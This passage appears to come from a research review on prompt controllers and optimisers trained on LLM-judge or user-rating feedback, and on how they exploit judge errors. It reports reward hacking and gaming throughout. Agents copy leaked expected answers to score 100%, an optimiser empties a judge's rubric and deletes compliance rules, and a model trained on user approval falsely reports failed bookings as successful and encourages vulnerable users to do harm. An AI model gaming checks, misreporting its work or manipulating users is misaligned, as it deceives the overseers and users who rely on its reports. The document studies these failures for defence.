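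How much a judge's errors matter depends on how the controller uses the scores. SafeCtrl-RL accepts or rejects individual answers, so each wrong score can lead directly to a bad decision. A bandit compares averages over many answers, and Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable measure for comparing whole systems this way. But a single correlation does not show how much the judge's bias differs between prompts.

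A better audit for a bandit would run every prompt in the pool on the same requests, have people and the judge score the answers, and check whether both find the same differences between prompts. Using the same requests also reduces the labelling needed, because differences between requests cancel out. In Landesberg's data, those differences accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores, so this audit might need only a third or a quarter as many answers as one that used different requests for each prompt.

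Asking the judge to compare two answers may also help. On 7,000 pairs, this raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, mainly by breaking ties. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. A bandit that used comparisons would also have to generate a second answer to every request, under a different prompt.

### Errors among selected answers

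Even a well-designed audit measures the judge's errors only on the answers the auditor collected. The judge's errors may be more common among the controller's answers than in the audit, because the controller selects for high scores and this magnifies bias.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected answers from four models, many of them given during attempts to get around the models' safety training, and kept only those that one automatic judge had rated as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and found that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. They counted an answer as harmful even if it only partly complied with the request or gave wrong information in doing so.

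Four other safety judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of the same answers, and changing one judge's threshold did not fix this. These judges had agreed well with people in earlier tests on more ordinary material. The first judge's selection had removed most of the easy cases, so the results don't show that the other judges are useless on ordinary answers, but a controller's selection can also remove easy cases.

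This study's selection favoured answers that looked harmful, which produced many false alarms. A controller favours answers that look safe, so the expected error is missed harm. The study cannot show how common missed harm would be, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had passed.

Adding a second judge is a weak check when both judges make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem in judgements of quality when it compared general-purpose language models with classifier-like judges that return only probabilities. On criteria with graded scores, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with human labels. Passing uncertain cases from one kind to the other improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the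 best single judge.

A larger audit of ordinary answers would not solve this either. Suppose the judge always misses one kind of harmful answer, which makes up one in a thousand of the harmful answers the model normally gives. An audit of 50 harmful answers has only a 5% chance of including one. If a safeguard prompt makes that kind common, the judge will rate the prompt as very safe and the controller will use it more. To catch this, people have to label answers from the prompts the controller now uses most, and do so again whenever those prompts change.

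## Experiments: optimising prompts and models against a judge

Researchers have tested whether optimising for a judge's scores exploits the judge's errors, which an audit cannot show. They optimised prompts, choices between answers, or a model's weights against one judge, then checked the results with another measure.

### Prompts that add their own rules

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared two programs that rewrite prompts using a language model's feedback. TextGrad has the model criticise an answer, then revises the prompt to address the criticism. PrefPO, their own method, keeps a growing pool of prompts. It draws two at random, has a model compare the answers they produce, and rewrites the losing prompt. That model sees the answers and the criteria but not the prompts, so it can judge a prompt only by the answers it produces.

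The task used 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences or a ban on commas. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 tries. TextGrad and PrefPO each had 15 rounds to reword every request until GPT-4o met its requirements reliably, with GPT-5 supplying the feedback. Singhal and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 check the reworded prompts for "prompt hacking", which meant restricting the form of the answer more than the requirements did, in a way that made a pass more likely. For example, TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65.

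| Prompts | Flagged as gaming | Requests where all 20 answers passed | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% | 14.7 |

TextGrad and PrefPO have nearly the same pass rates, with margins of error of about six points, so the pass rates don't show how differently the two methods reached them.

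The flags are less certain than the pass rates, because nobody compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with human ones. Some flags on the original requests look like false alarms. For example, GPT-4.1 flagged one request for asking for an answer in English, because the criteria did not mention language. GPT-4.1 had instructions to examine every line, so a longer prompt gives it more chances to be wrong. If every stretch of text as long as an original request had a 12.8% chance of a false flag, false flags alone could reach 26% for the minimal version, 47% for PrefPO and 87% for TextGrad. That assumption is extreme, and the published examples include real gaming. But the figures fit the results closely enough that the gap between 37% and 86% may partly reflect longer prompts.

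It is also unclear how much the gaming matters, because an answer with 65 sentences still meets a requirement of at least 50. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make answers worse in ways the score doesn't measure, but they rated the prompts for readability and did not measure the quality of the answers.

For safeguard prompts, the equivalent would be a rule that makes the model stricter than the operator intended. A program that rewrites prompts to satisfy a guard model might add "never name a medicine". Every answer about paracetamol would then pass without helping the parent. SafeCtrl-RL could write such a rule, and a test made up only of harmful requests would not detect the loss of helpful answers.

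A controller with a fixed pool of prompts cannot add such rules, but the pool may already contain them if the operator used a program like TextGrad to write it. A reviewer may also miss the harmful line in a prompt 15 times as long as the original.

### Feedback within a conversation

Pan and colleagues (2024) studied models that revise their own work in response to feedback. According to Wahi, they showed that a model can exploit this feedback without any change to its weights. Wahi adds that a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil one answer, but a misleading instruction saved in a shared prompt affects every later request that uses it.

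The PrefPO experiment extends this work to prompts that people might save and reuse, but it does not show how quickly repeated feedback leads a model to exploit a judge's errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) suggests that repeated revision may exploit a safety filter's mistakes more strongly than independent sampling does, but does not test this.

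SafeCtrl-RL uses this kind of loop, but a controller that only picks from a pool passes no scores to any model that writes text.

### How hard to select among answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) are the usual source for the *overoptimisation curve*, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality first rises and then falls. Human ratings are too expensive for thousands of measurements, so the researchers use one fixed reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They train weaker judges on its preference labels, optimise against those judges, and measure the result with the fixed model.

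Later work has shown that the curve can take other shapes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed systems that generate $n$ answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. Let $u$ be an answer's rank by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $v(u)$ be the average true value of answers at that rank. The chosen answer's expected true value is

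$$V(n) = \int_0^1 v(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ puts more weight on the highest ranks. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under mild conditions $V(n)$ changes direction at most once. True quality can therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The rise and fall occurs when a judge is right about most answers but wrong about the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank up to 0.95, but the top 5% are worthless and rank that high only because of an error in the judge. Then $V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$.

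| Answers generated | Average rank of the chosen answer | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Here, stopping at four answers is best. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for this turning point using a sample of answers that have both the judge's score and a trusted score. It also works for a softer kind of selection, which generates a fixed number of answers and picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts. The operator should raise $\lambda$ as long as, among the answers the system would currently pick, higher-scoring ones are still truly better on average. At the turning point, the covariance between score and true value among these answers is zero.

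In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single request and deliberately made the judge wrong about the top-scoring ones. Even when it was wrong about only 5% of them, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true value than keeping the top answer out of 50. In a second experiment, they used Gao and colleagues' method to train small judges on the preferences of a fixed reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. With several of these judges, true value rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and tuning found the peak. When a judge's scores disagreed with the fixed model's throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

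The fixed reward model stands in for human raters, so these runs only show how one model's scores change when a system optimises another's. HedgeTune has the same problem, because Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the trusted scores from a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model. If that model shares the errors of the judge being optimised, the tuning will stop too late.

The curve can also appear with three prompts. Suppose their true averages are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.60, and the judge's averages are 0.80, 0.83 and 0.65. A controller that uses them equally gets a true average of 0.72. As it favours higher scores, it mostly drops the third prompt, and the true average rises to about 0.77. It then moves from the first prompt to the second, and the average falls to 0.76. The fall is small because the worst the controller can do is settle on the prompt the judge scores highest,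 whereas in the table each extra answer is another chance to draw a worthless one. A pool with a badly overrated prompt would produce a larger fall.

### A safety filter followed by a quality judge

Wachi and colleagues studied a design that resembles the safety gate. The system generates many answers, discards those that a guard model rejects, and sends the remaining answer with the highest quality score. If the guard misses an unsafe answer, the system may well send it, since a detailed answer to a dangerous question can look very helpful.

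They collected 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and the HarmBench classifier, which had no part in the selection, labelled the chosen ones. With one answer per request, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe according to the classifier. This share rose to 13.4% when the reward model from Safe RLHF chose among all 256 answers, but fell to 6.8% when Skywork-Reward-V2 chose from the same answers.

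The guard made the same filtering mistakes for both reward models. In 1.6% of cases, every answer that passed was unsafe, so the choice of reward model made no difference. In the other cases, an unsafe answer was selected only if it outscored all the safe ones, which happened 11.7% of the time with the Safe RLHF model and 5.3% with Skywork. An operator therefore cannot predict how often unsafe answers will be selected from the guard's error rate alone.

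These percentages depend on a classifier that made many mistakes in Eiras and colleagues' audit. Wachi and colleagues do not treat its labels as ground truth. They also had GPT-5 mini score the answers chosen by the Safe RLHF model, counting both safety and helpfulness, and those scores got worse as the number of candidates grew.

A cautious selection rule, which avoids concentrating on the top-scoring answers, helps only when the highest scores are the misleading ones. In tests, it did less damage than plain selection with the Safe RLHF model, but was slightly worse with Skywork, giving 8.7% unsafe answers compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

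A prompt controller with a gated reward can make the same mistake on average. Suppose answers under two prompts pass the guard equally often, but 2% of the first prompt's passing answers are unsafe, compared with 8% of the second's. If the quality judge gives unsafe answers 0.9 and safe ones 0.7, the first prompt averages 0.704 and the second 0.716. The controller therefore learns to use the second prompt, which produces four times as many undetected unsafe answers. Because it only chooses between the prompts, it cannot raise the unsafe share above 8%. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the system chose individual answers instead, and the quality judge greatly overrated some unsafe ones. The unsafe share rose from about 2% to nearly 100% with 8,192 candidates.

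Skywork's good result here is surprising, because the same version scored meaningless text above GPT-5's answers in the gibberish study. A flaw in a judge does harm only if the system produces answers that trigger it, and the Qwen model presumably almost never wrote meaningless text.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a judge as its only source of reward. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution. A separate program recorded whether the answer was correct, but its results played no part in training.

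Lyu and colleagues studied seven judges and 14 patterns of worthless answer that can fool a judge, such as a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they measured how often the model wrote each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which they call *exposure*, is

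$$256 \times \text{how often the model writes the pattern} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that makes up 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. Training is predicted to exploit the more common pattern first, although the rarer one looks worse in an audit of the judge.

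The model wrote such patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore added them to an earlier round of training, in different amounts, so that how often the model wrote a pattern did not depend on how easily that pattern fooled the judge. The table shows the number of runs in which each measure correctly identified the first pattern that training exploited.

| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Model's rate of writing it alone |
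|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of the 36 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | – |
| 6 runs with only two patterns added | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows are the stronger evidence, because the team designed those ten runs to separate exposure from the simpler measures. Exposure also gave a fair estimate of when exploitation would begin: the higher the exposure, the earlier it began.

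The judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether training would exploit it. Training exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Fixing a known flaw also helped little. In two 300-step runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that training had exploited first, and training began to exploit another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

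The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it seldom solved before training. The training method rewards an answer by how far it outscores the model's other answers to the same problem. When most of those answers fail, a trick that the judge accepts scores far above them, and its effect on the model was about 2.6 times as strong as on easy problems.

The study used one small model, and no exploitation appeared in the three runs without added patterns. It therefore supports a prediction about which flaw training will exploit first, but not about how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training. The prediction also covers only the first pattern exploited, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

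An operator could use the same multiplication to compare safeguard prompts. With a pass-or-fail judge, the operator would multiply the share of a prompt's answers that are unsafe and of a certain kind by the judge's miss rate for that kind. This gives the share of the prompt's answers that are of that kind and pass despite being unsafe. In the audit by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed harmful stories three times as often as harmful plain answers. A prompt that led the model to answer with stories would therefore get three times as many unsafe answers past the judge as one that led to plain answers, if both produced the same share of unsafe answers.

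Training changes the first factor in this product, because each reward makes the model write the pattern more often. A controller does not change the model, so a prompt's rate of such answers stays the same however often the controller uses it, as long as the requests stay similar. The operator can therefore measure that rate before deployment.

### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users are the judge and a model trains on their approval. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. Over several rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

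In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, but gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's test results but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

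These experiments used simulated users, and later work gives reason to be careful with them. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users flattered the model more than human users did. In human conversations, flattery by one side encouraged flattery by the other, but in simulated ones the model flattered less when the user became more flattering. The rates that Williams and colleagues measured may therefore be higher or lower than those in real services. They do cite some evidence from people, a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who rated factual answers and code.

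*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of flattery in models that had not yet had any feedback training, although an attempt to reproduce the finding on OpenAI's models failed. A safeguard prompt may therefore bring out a tendency that the model already has.

The learner's knowledge of its users also matters. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a study of training on mixed groups of users, notes that in theory a learner that cannot tell types of user apart optimises for their average. The same is true of a controller. Suppose 2% of users are easily led and rate a supportive prompt 0.9 on average and a frank one 0.4, while everyone else rates them 0.5 and 0.8.

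| Controller's choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Supportive prompt for everyone | 0.508 |
| Frank prompt for everyone | 0.792 |
| Supportive for the 2%, frank for the rest | 0.802 |

Without context, the controller chooses the frank prompt for everyone. If the description of the request reveals who is easily led, a contextual controller gives those users the supportive prompt. The average rating rises by only 0.01, so an operator watching the average will hardly notice. Reviewing the prompts may not prevent this, because the supportive prompt could be suitable for most people. The operator would have to keep such traits out of the context, as far as the wording of requests allows, or check the answers for vulnerable users separately.

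### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a controller on one judge's feedback to choose among a few reviewed safeguard prompts, then had a different judge or people check its choices. CCLUB had a fixed pool, but the same judges trained and graded it. Wachi and colleagues used a separate classifier, but their system selected answers instead of prompts.

Researchers could use CCLUB's pool of 90 prompts to test directly, with no further training, whether selecting among fixed prompts is enough to cause overoptimisation. They could draw random sub-pools of 3, 10 and 30 prompts, take the prompt the judge scores highest in each, and have people grade new answers written under those prompts. Selection would be enough if larger sub-pools raised the judge's scores while the human grades fell.

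The original judge should also score the new answers. If a selected prompt scored lower than it did when it was selected, the drop would show how much of its lead was luck. If the judge still scored the selected prompts above others on the new answers, but people ranked them below those others, the cause would more likely be the judge's bias.

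## Reports from deployed systems

A limited search of research papers found no public account of a bandit choosing safeguard prompts in production, although a company could run one without publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* described the closest system in August 2025, a router that picked a model, rather than a safeguard prompt, for each request. OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, such as users switching models.

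Two better-documented cases each cover part of the problem. One is a set of loops that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score. The other is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI trained partly on users' ratings and withdrew within days.

### Rewriting prompts for contract review

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production. Nine of the ten test suites cover contracts and compliance, and the tenth covers code quality. In the contract loops, an agent reviews a document, a judge compares its findings with reference answers, and an optimiser (another language model) rewrites the agent's prompt to raise the pass rate. In the code loop, the optimiser rewrites the judge's prompt instead, to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings.

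In an early version of the code loop, the judge rated software from 1 to 5 and was off by 0.96 on average. The optimiser then replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, so the program that collected the ratings entered a 3 for everything. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the loop adopted the emptied prompt. A person found the fault in an audit.

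The original judge was evidently poor, since answering 3 every time did slightly better. Comparing it with a constant answer would have revealed this before any optimisation. A prompt controller can have the same fault without rewriting anything. Suppose the program counts every failed call to the judge as a safety score of 0.95, and a prompt's true average is 0.90. Whenever the judge fails on one of the prompt's answers, perhaps because the answer is too long, the prompt gets a higher score than its true average. The program should record scores from failed calls as missing and count the failures for each prompt.

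In the contract loops, the agents could at first open files, and their working folder still held results from earlier tests, including the expected answers. Agents looked up the current case in these files and copied the answer, scoring 100% on a suite of 47 cases. After Wahi removed the old results and the file tools, the same agent passed 32 cases (68.1%). Scores on five other suites fell from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9%. Some of the drop may come from losing the tools, because four cases timed out when a prompt told the agent to read a file it could no longer open.

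A mistake in the suite exposed the copying. One reference answer called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation. No agent would reach that conclusion through an honest review, but the agents that had read the files passed the case.

In the compliance suites, a judge also compares the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's. This judge favoured certain standard terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The size of the rise is uncertain because the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. No compliance suite has more than 19 cases, and no number of cases up to 19 can produce both percentages.

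A wrong label did more damage. A program turned reviewers' comments into labels by searching for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, it marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement that lacked required tax clauses was therefore labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score rose because the agent no longer checked for the tax clauses. A controller that chooses from a fixed pool of prompts cannot delete a rule, but the same label would push it towards any prompt that lacks the rule.

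### Trying to fix the judge

Wahi also tried to make the code judge more reliable by tuning its prompt on 15 repositories. The tuned judge gave exactly the reference rating for 80% of those, but for only 51.9% of all 54. This looks like overfitting, which is common when tuning on few examples, but the source of the reference ratings also varied. Senior engineers rated 15 repositories, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39. If Wahi tuned the judge on the engineers' 15, it matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39 (41%), and errors in the model's ratings may explain part of the drop.

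Four rounds of rewriting the rubric, with stricter definitions, score caps and checking steps, never raised agreement on the 54 repositories above its starting level of 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% when Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its rating instead of after. That is only three more repositories than at the start, from a single run, so the change is worth trying but far from proven.

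### Five layers of defence

Wahi calls the redesigned system PROCTOR. Its central rule is that a language model's approval is never enough to change a prompt.

Test runs are now isolated. The agents have no file tools, and their workspace holds no earlier results, so they cannot copy the expected answers.

PROCTOR also divides the work so that no component both proposes a change and applies it. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a change, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of these models has tools, and a separate coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes. The optimiser can still draft a change that scores well without being an improvement, but it cannot apply that change by itself.

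Mechanical checks screen each draft for simple faults before the Teacher sees it. A draft is limited to one new example and, normally, two edits to the instructions. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and it must keep the prompt's output format the same. The emptied rubric should fail this last check. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. If a change passes both the checks and the Teacher, the coordinating agent applies it, reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

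The coordinating agent also sets some cases aside at the start. The other models never see these cases, and the coordinating agent sees only the overall pass rate on them, which helps it detect prompts that improve only on the training cases. PROCTOR skips this step for the seven of its ten suites that have fewer than 20 cases. Unseen cases also cannot expose every kind of gaming, because the same judge grades them. Explanations full of terms the judge scores highly would do well on new cases too. If the unseen cases had the same wrong labels, deleting the tax rules would also appear to improve results on them.

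Finally, Wahi turned the accidental impossible case into a deliberate test. Each suite contains a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers a search for leaked answers. The check works no matter how the answers leaked, unless an agent fails the planted case on purpose. It does not detect an agent that has only learned the judge's preferred wording.

### What the defences stopped

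Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Change added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The total probably overstates what the finished system stopped. The placeholder entry is the emptied rubric, which Wahi says the automatic selection had approved. The impossible-case entry refers to the copied answers, which date from before the isolated runs. The two drafts with too many examples seem to result from mismatched rules, since the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one.

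The six reversals are more informative because the Teacher had approved all six changes. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, probably from eight of nine cases to three. The Teacher only reads a proposed change, which did not reveal how the agent would behave. An operator who approves safeguard prompts by reading them faces the same limit.

After the Teacher rejects a draft, the optimiser can revise it in the same conversation, with the Teacher's objections in view, for up to three attempts. A draft that finally passes may therefore suit the Teacher better without being better. The scan for forbidden instructions recognises only the phrasings on its list. Some errors have no mechanical remedy. In one case, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term in a contract, and the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.

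The best evidence that a loop improved the agent comes from a suite of 100 contract cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 unseen ones. Wahi considers such a close match unlikely to be coincidence. However, the gain on unseen cases amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by up to one case.

All of this is one author's account of a system that outsiders cannot inspect. The suites are small, every model came from one family, and most figures come from single runs. Nobody has independently replicated the work. Wahi's comparison of weights, outputs and prompts cites the same incidents, so it is not separate confirmation. The incidents are useful examples of what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often it happens.

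### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case involved ratings from real users, whereas the feedback in Wahi's loops came from reference answers and a judge. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by the following Monday it was withdrawing the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two public accounts, describes the updated model as overly flattering and agreeable, and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

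The update changed the model's weights and did not involve choosing between prompts. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

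OpenAI did not publish a test with only the new reward removed, so the reward's exact contribution is unknown. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that internal teams blamed giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

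Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

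The A/B test was a poor check on the training reward because both measured whether users liked the answers. The expert testers applied a different standard and noticed that something was wrong. SafeCtrl-RL and CCLUB had the same weakness as the A/B test, since the judges that trained each controller also graded it.

OpenAI first tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. An operator can change a prompt quickly, which is useful in an emergency, but OpenAI published no measurement of how much the new prompt helped.

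According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored model dated from late March and was among the recent versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What a heart measures

A study at Meta better isolates the effect of such a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart. They then used this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight the prediction had. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

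| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised model sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user had not finished. Both optimised models ended their answers with a question about half as often as the baseline. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped.

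For the paracetamol question, these biases could lead a controller that learned from hearts to avoid both the strict prompt, which produces refusals, and the clarifying prompt, which produces questions, even if those prompts were right for the request.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score nevertheless had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Checking a judge against live ratings shows how well it predicts those ratings, but an operator still needs to find out whether the ratings reflect good answers.

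### Few ratings, and late ones

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 95% interval for the 9.7% rise ran from 0.7% to 18.7%. A controller would need about 1.6 million answers for each prompt, or roughly 150 million for a pool of 90 prompts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise.

The users who rate can also differ from those who don't. Suppose a frank prompt satisfies 80% of users and a flattering one 70%. Under the frank prompt, 1% of users leave a rating, whether satisfied or not. Under the flattering prompt, 2% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users leave one. The flattering prompt then gets 82% positive ratings and the frank one 80%, so the controller selects the prompt that satisfies fewer people.

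Late feedback causes a separate problem. Poon and colleagues, whose bandit chose between language models, acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or late and leave both problems to future work. In the earlier example of the upper-confidence-bound rule, the bounded-help prompt had only 16 ratings but the highest total, 0.87. If ratings take a day to arrive, that total stays the same until then, and a service with 10,000 requests a day would use a barely tested prompt 10,000 times. A simple remedy is to narrow the margin after each use instead of after each rating. The rule would then switch to the clarifying prompt after two requests.

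Some effects appear long after any rating. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible, but return visits cannot safely replace ratings, because the update had brought people back more often. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict.

### Organised ratings and changing models

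When few people rate, a small group can have a large influence. If a service gets 100 ratings a day and another 50 people agree to add one each, those 50 supply a third of the total. Han and colleagues describe live feedback as occasionally adversarial, but neither they nor OpenAI reports an organised campaign. A sustained campaign would create a lasting bias, and learners designed for corrupted feedback give little protection against that.

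The system can also change while the controller is in use. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each update may change how the model responds to a safeguard prompt, so the controller's old estimates may no longer apply. A new version of the judge causes the same problem, because its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

An incident at Anthropic shows how hard such changes are to diagnose. On 16 April 2026 the company added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. Broader tests, in which engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time, later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Two unrelated changes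 had already reduced quality for other users at other times. The combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

A controller's choices can affect the model if the operator later trains on the answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which was a system prompt, and the reward used to train that style favoured metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. During training, mentions also rose in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI found many in the examples it had used to train a later model. An error that the judge rewards under one safeguard prompt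 could spread in the same way to answers under every other prompt.

### Introducing a controller step by step

These cases suggest a cautious sequence of steps for deploying a prompt controller. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

The operator should start offline by running every prompt on the same logged requests without sending anyone the answers. The requests should include harmless ones that look dangerous, and people should label a sample of answers from each prompt. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists methods that learn from logged choices instead, but old logs contain little evidence about prompts that the service has never used. The operator should also test the scoring program at this stage, by making the judge fail on purpose to see what score the program records and by planting a few answers that are certainly unsafe. If every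 answer passes, the scoring is faulty. Evaluation will use most of the tokens. In Wahi's 100-case run, writing and reviewing changes took about 15,000 tokens, and testing took about 45 million.

The next step is to choose a small, fixed set of reviewed prompts. People should read each one and test it with individual lines removed, on every model that will use it, as Anthropic now does for Claude Code. The operator should drop any prompt whose safety could be below the minimum, given the margin of error. For the most dangerous kinds of request, such as those about self-harm or weapons, the controller should use one approved prompt and not explore.

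The surviving prompts can then go to a small, random share of traffic while everyone else keeps the current prompt. On a service with 100,000 requests a day, 1% provides 1,000 answers a day. Suppose the current prompt gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and a new one 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator needs about 2,300 correctly labelled answers from each prompt. Over those 2,300 answers, the new prompt would give real users about 23 more unsafe answers than the current one. The controller should update in batches after people have checked the results, rather than after every rating. The operator should also wait before each increase in traffic, so that slower effects have time to appear.

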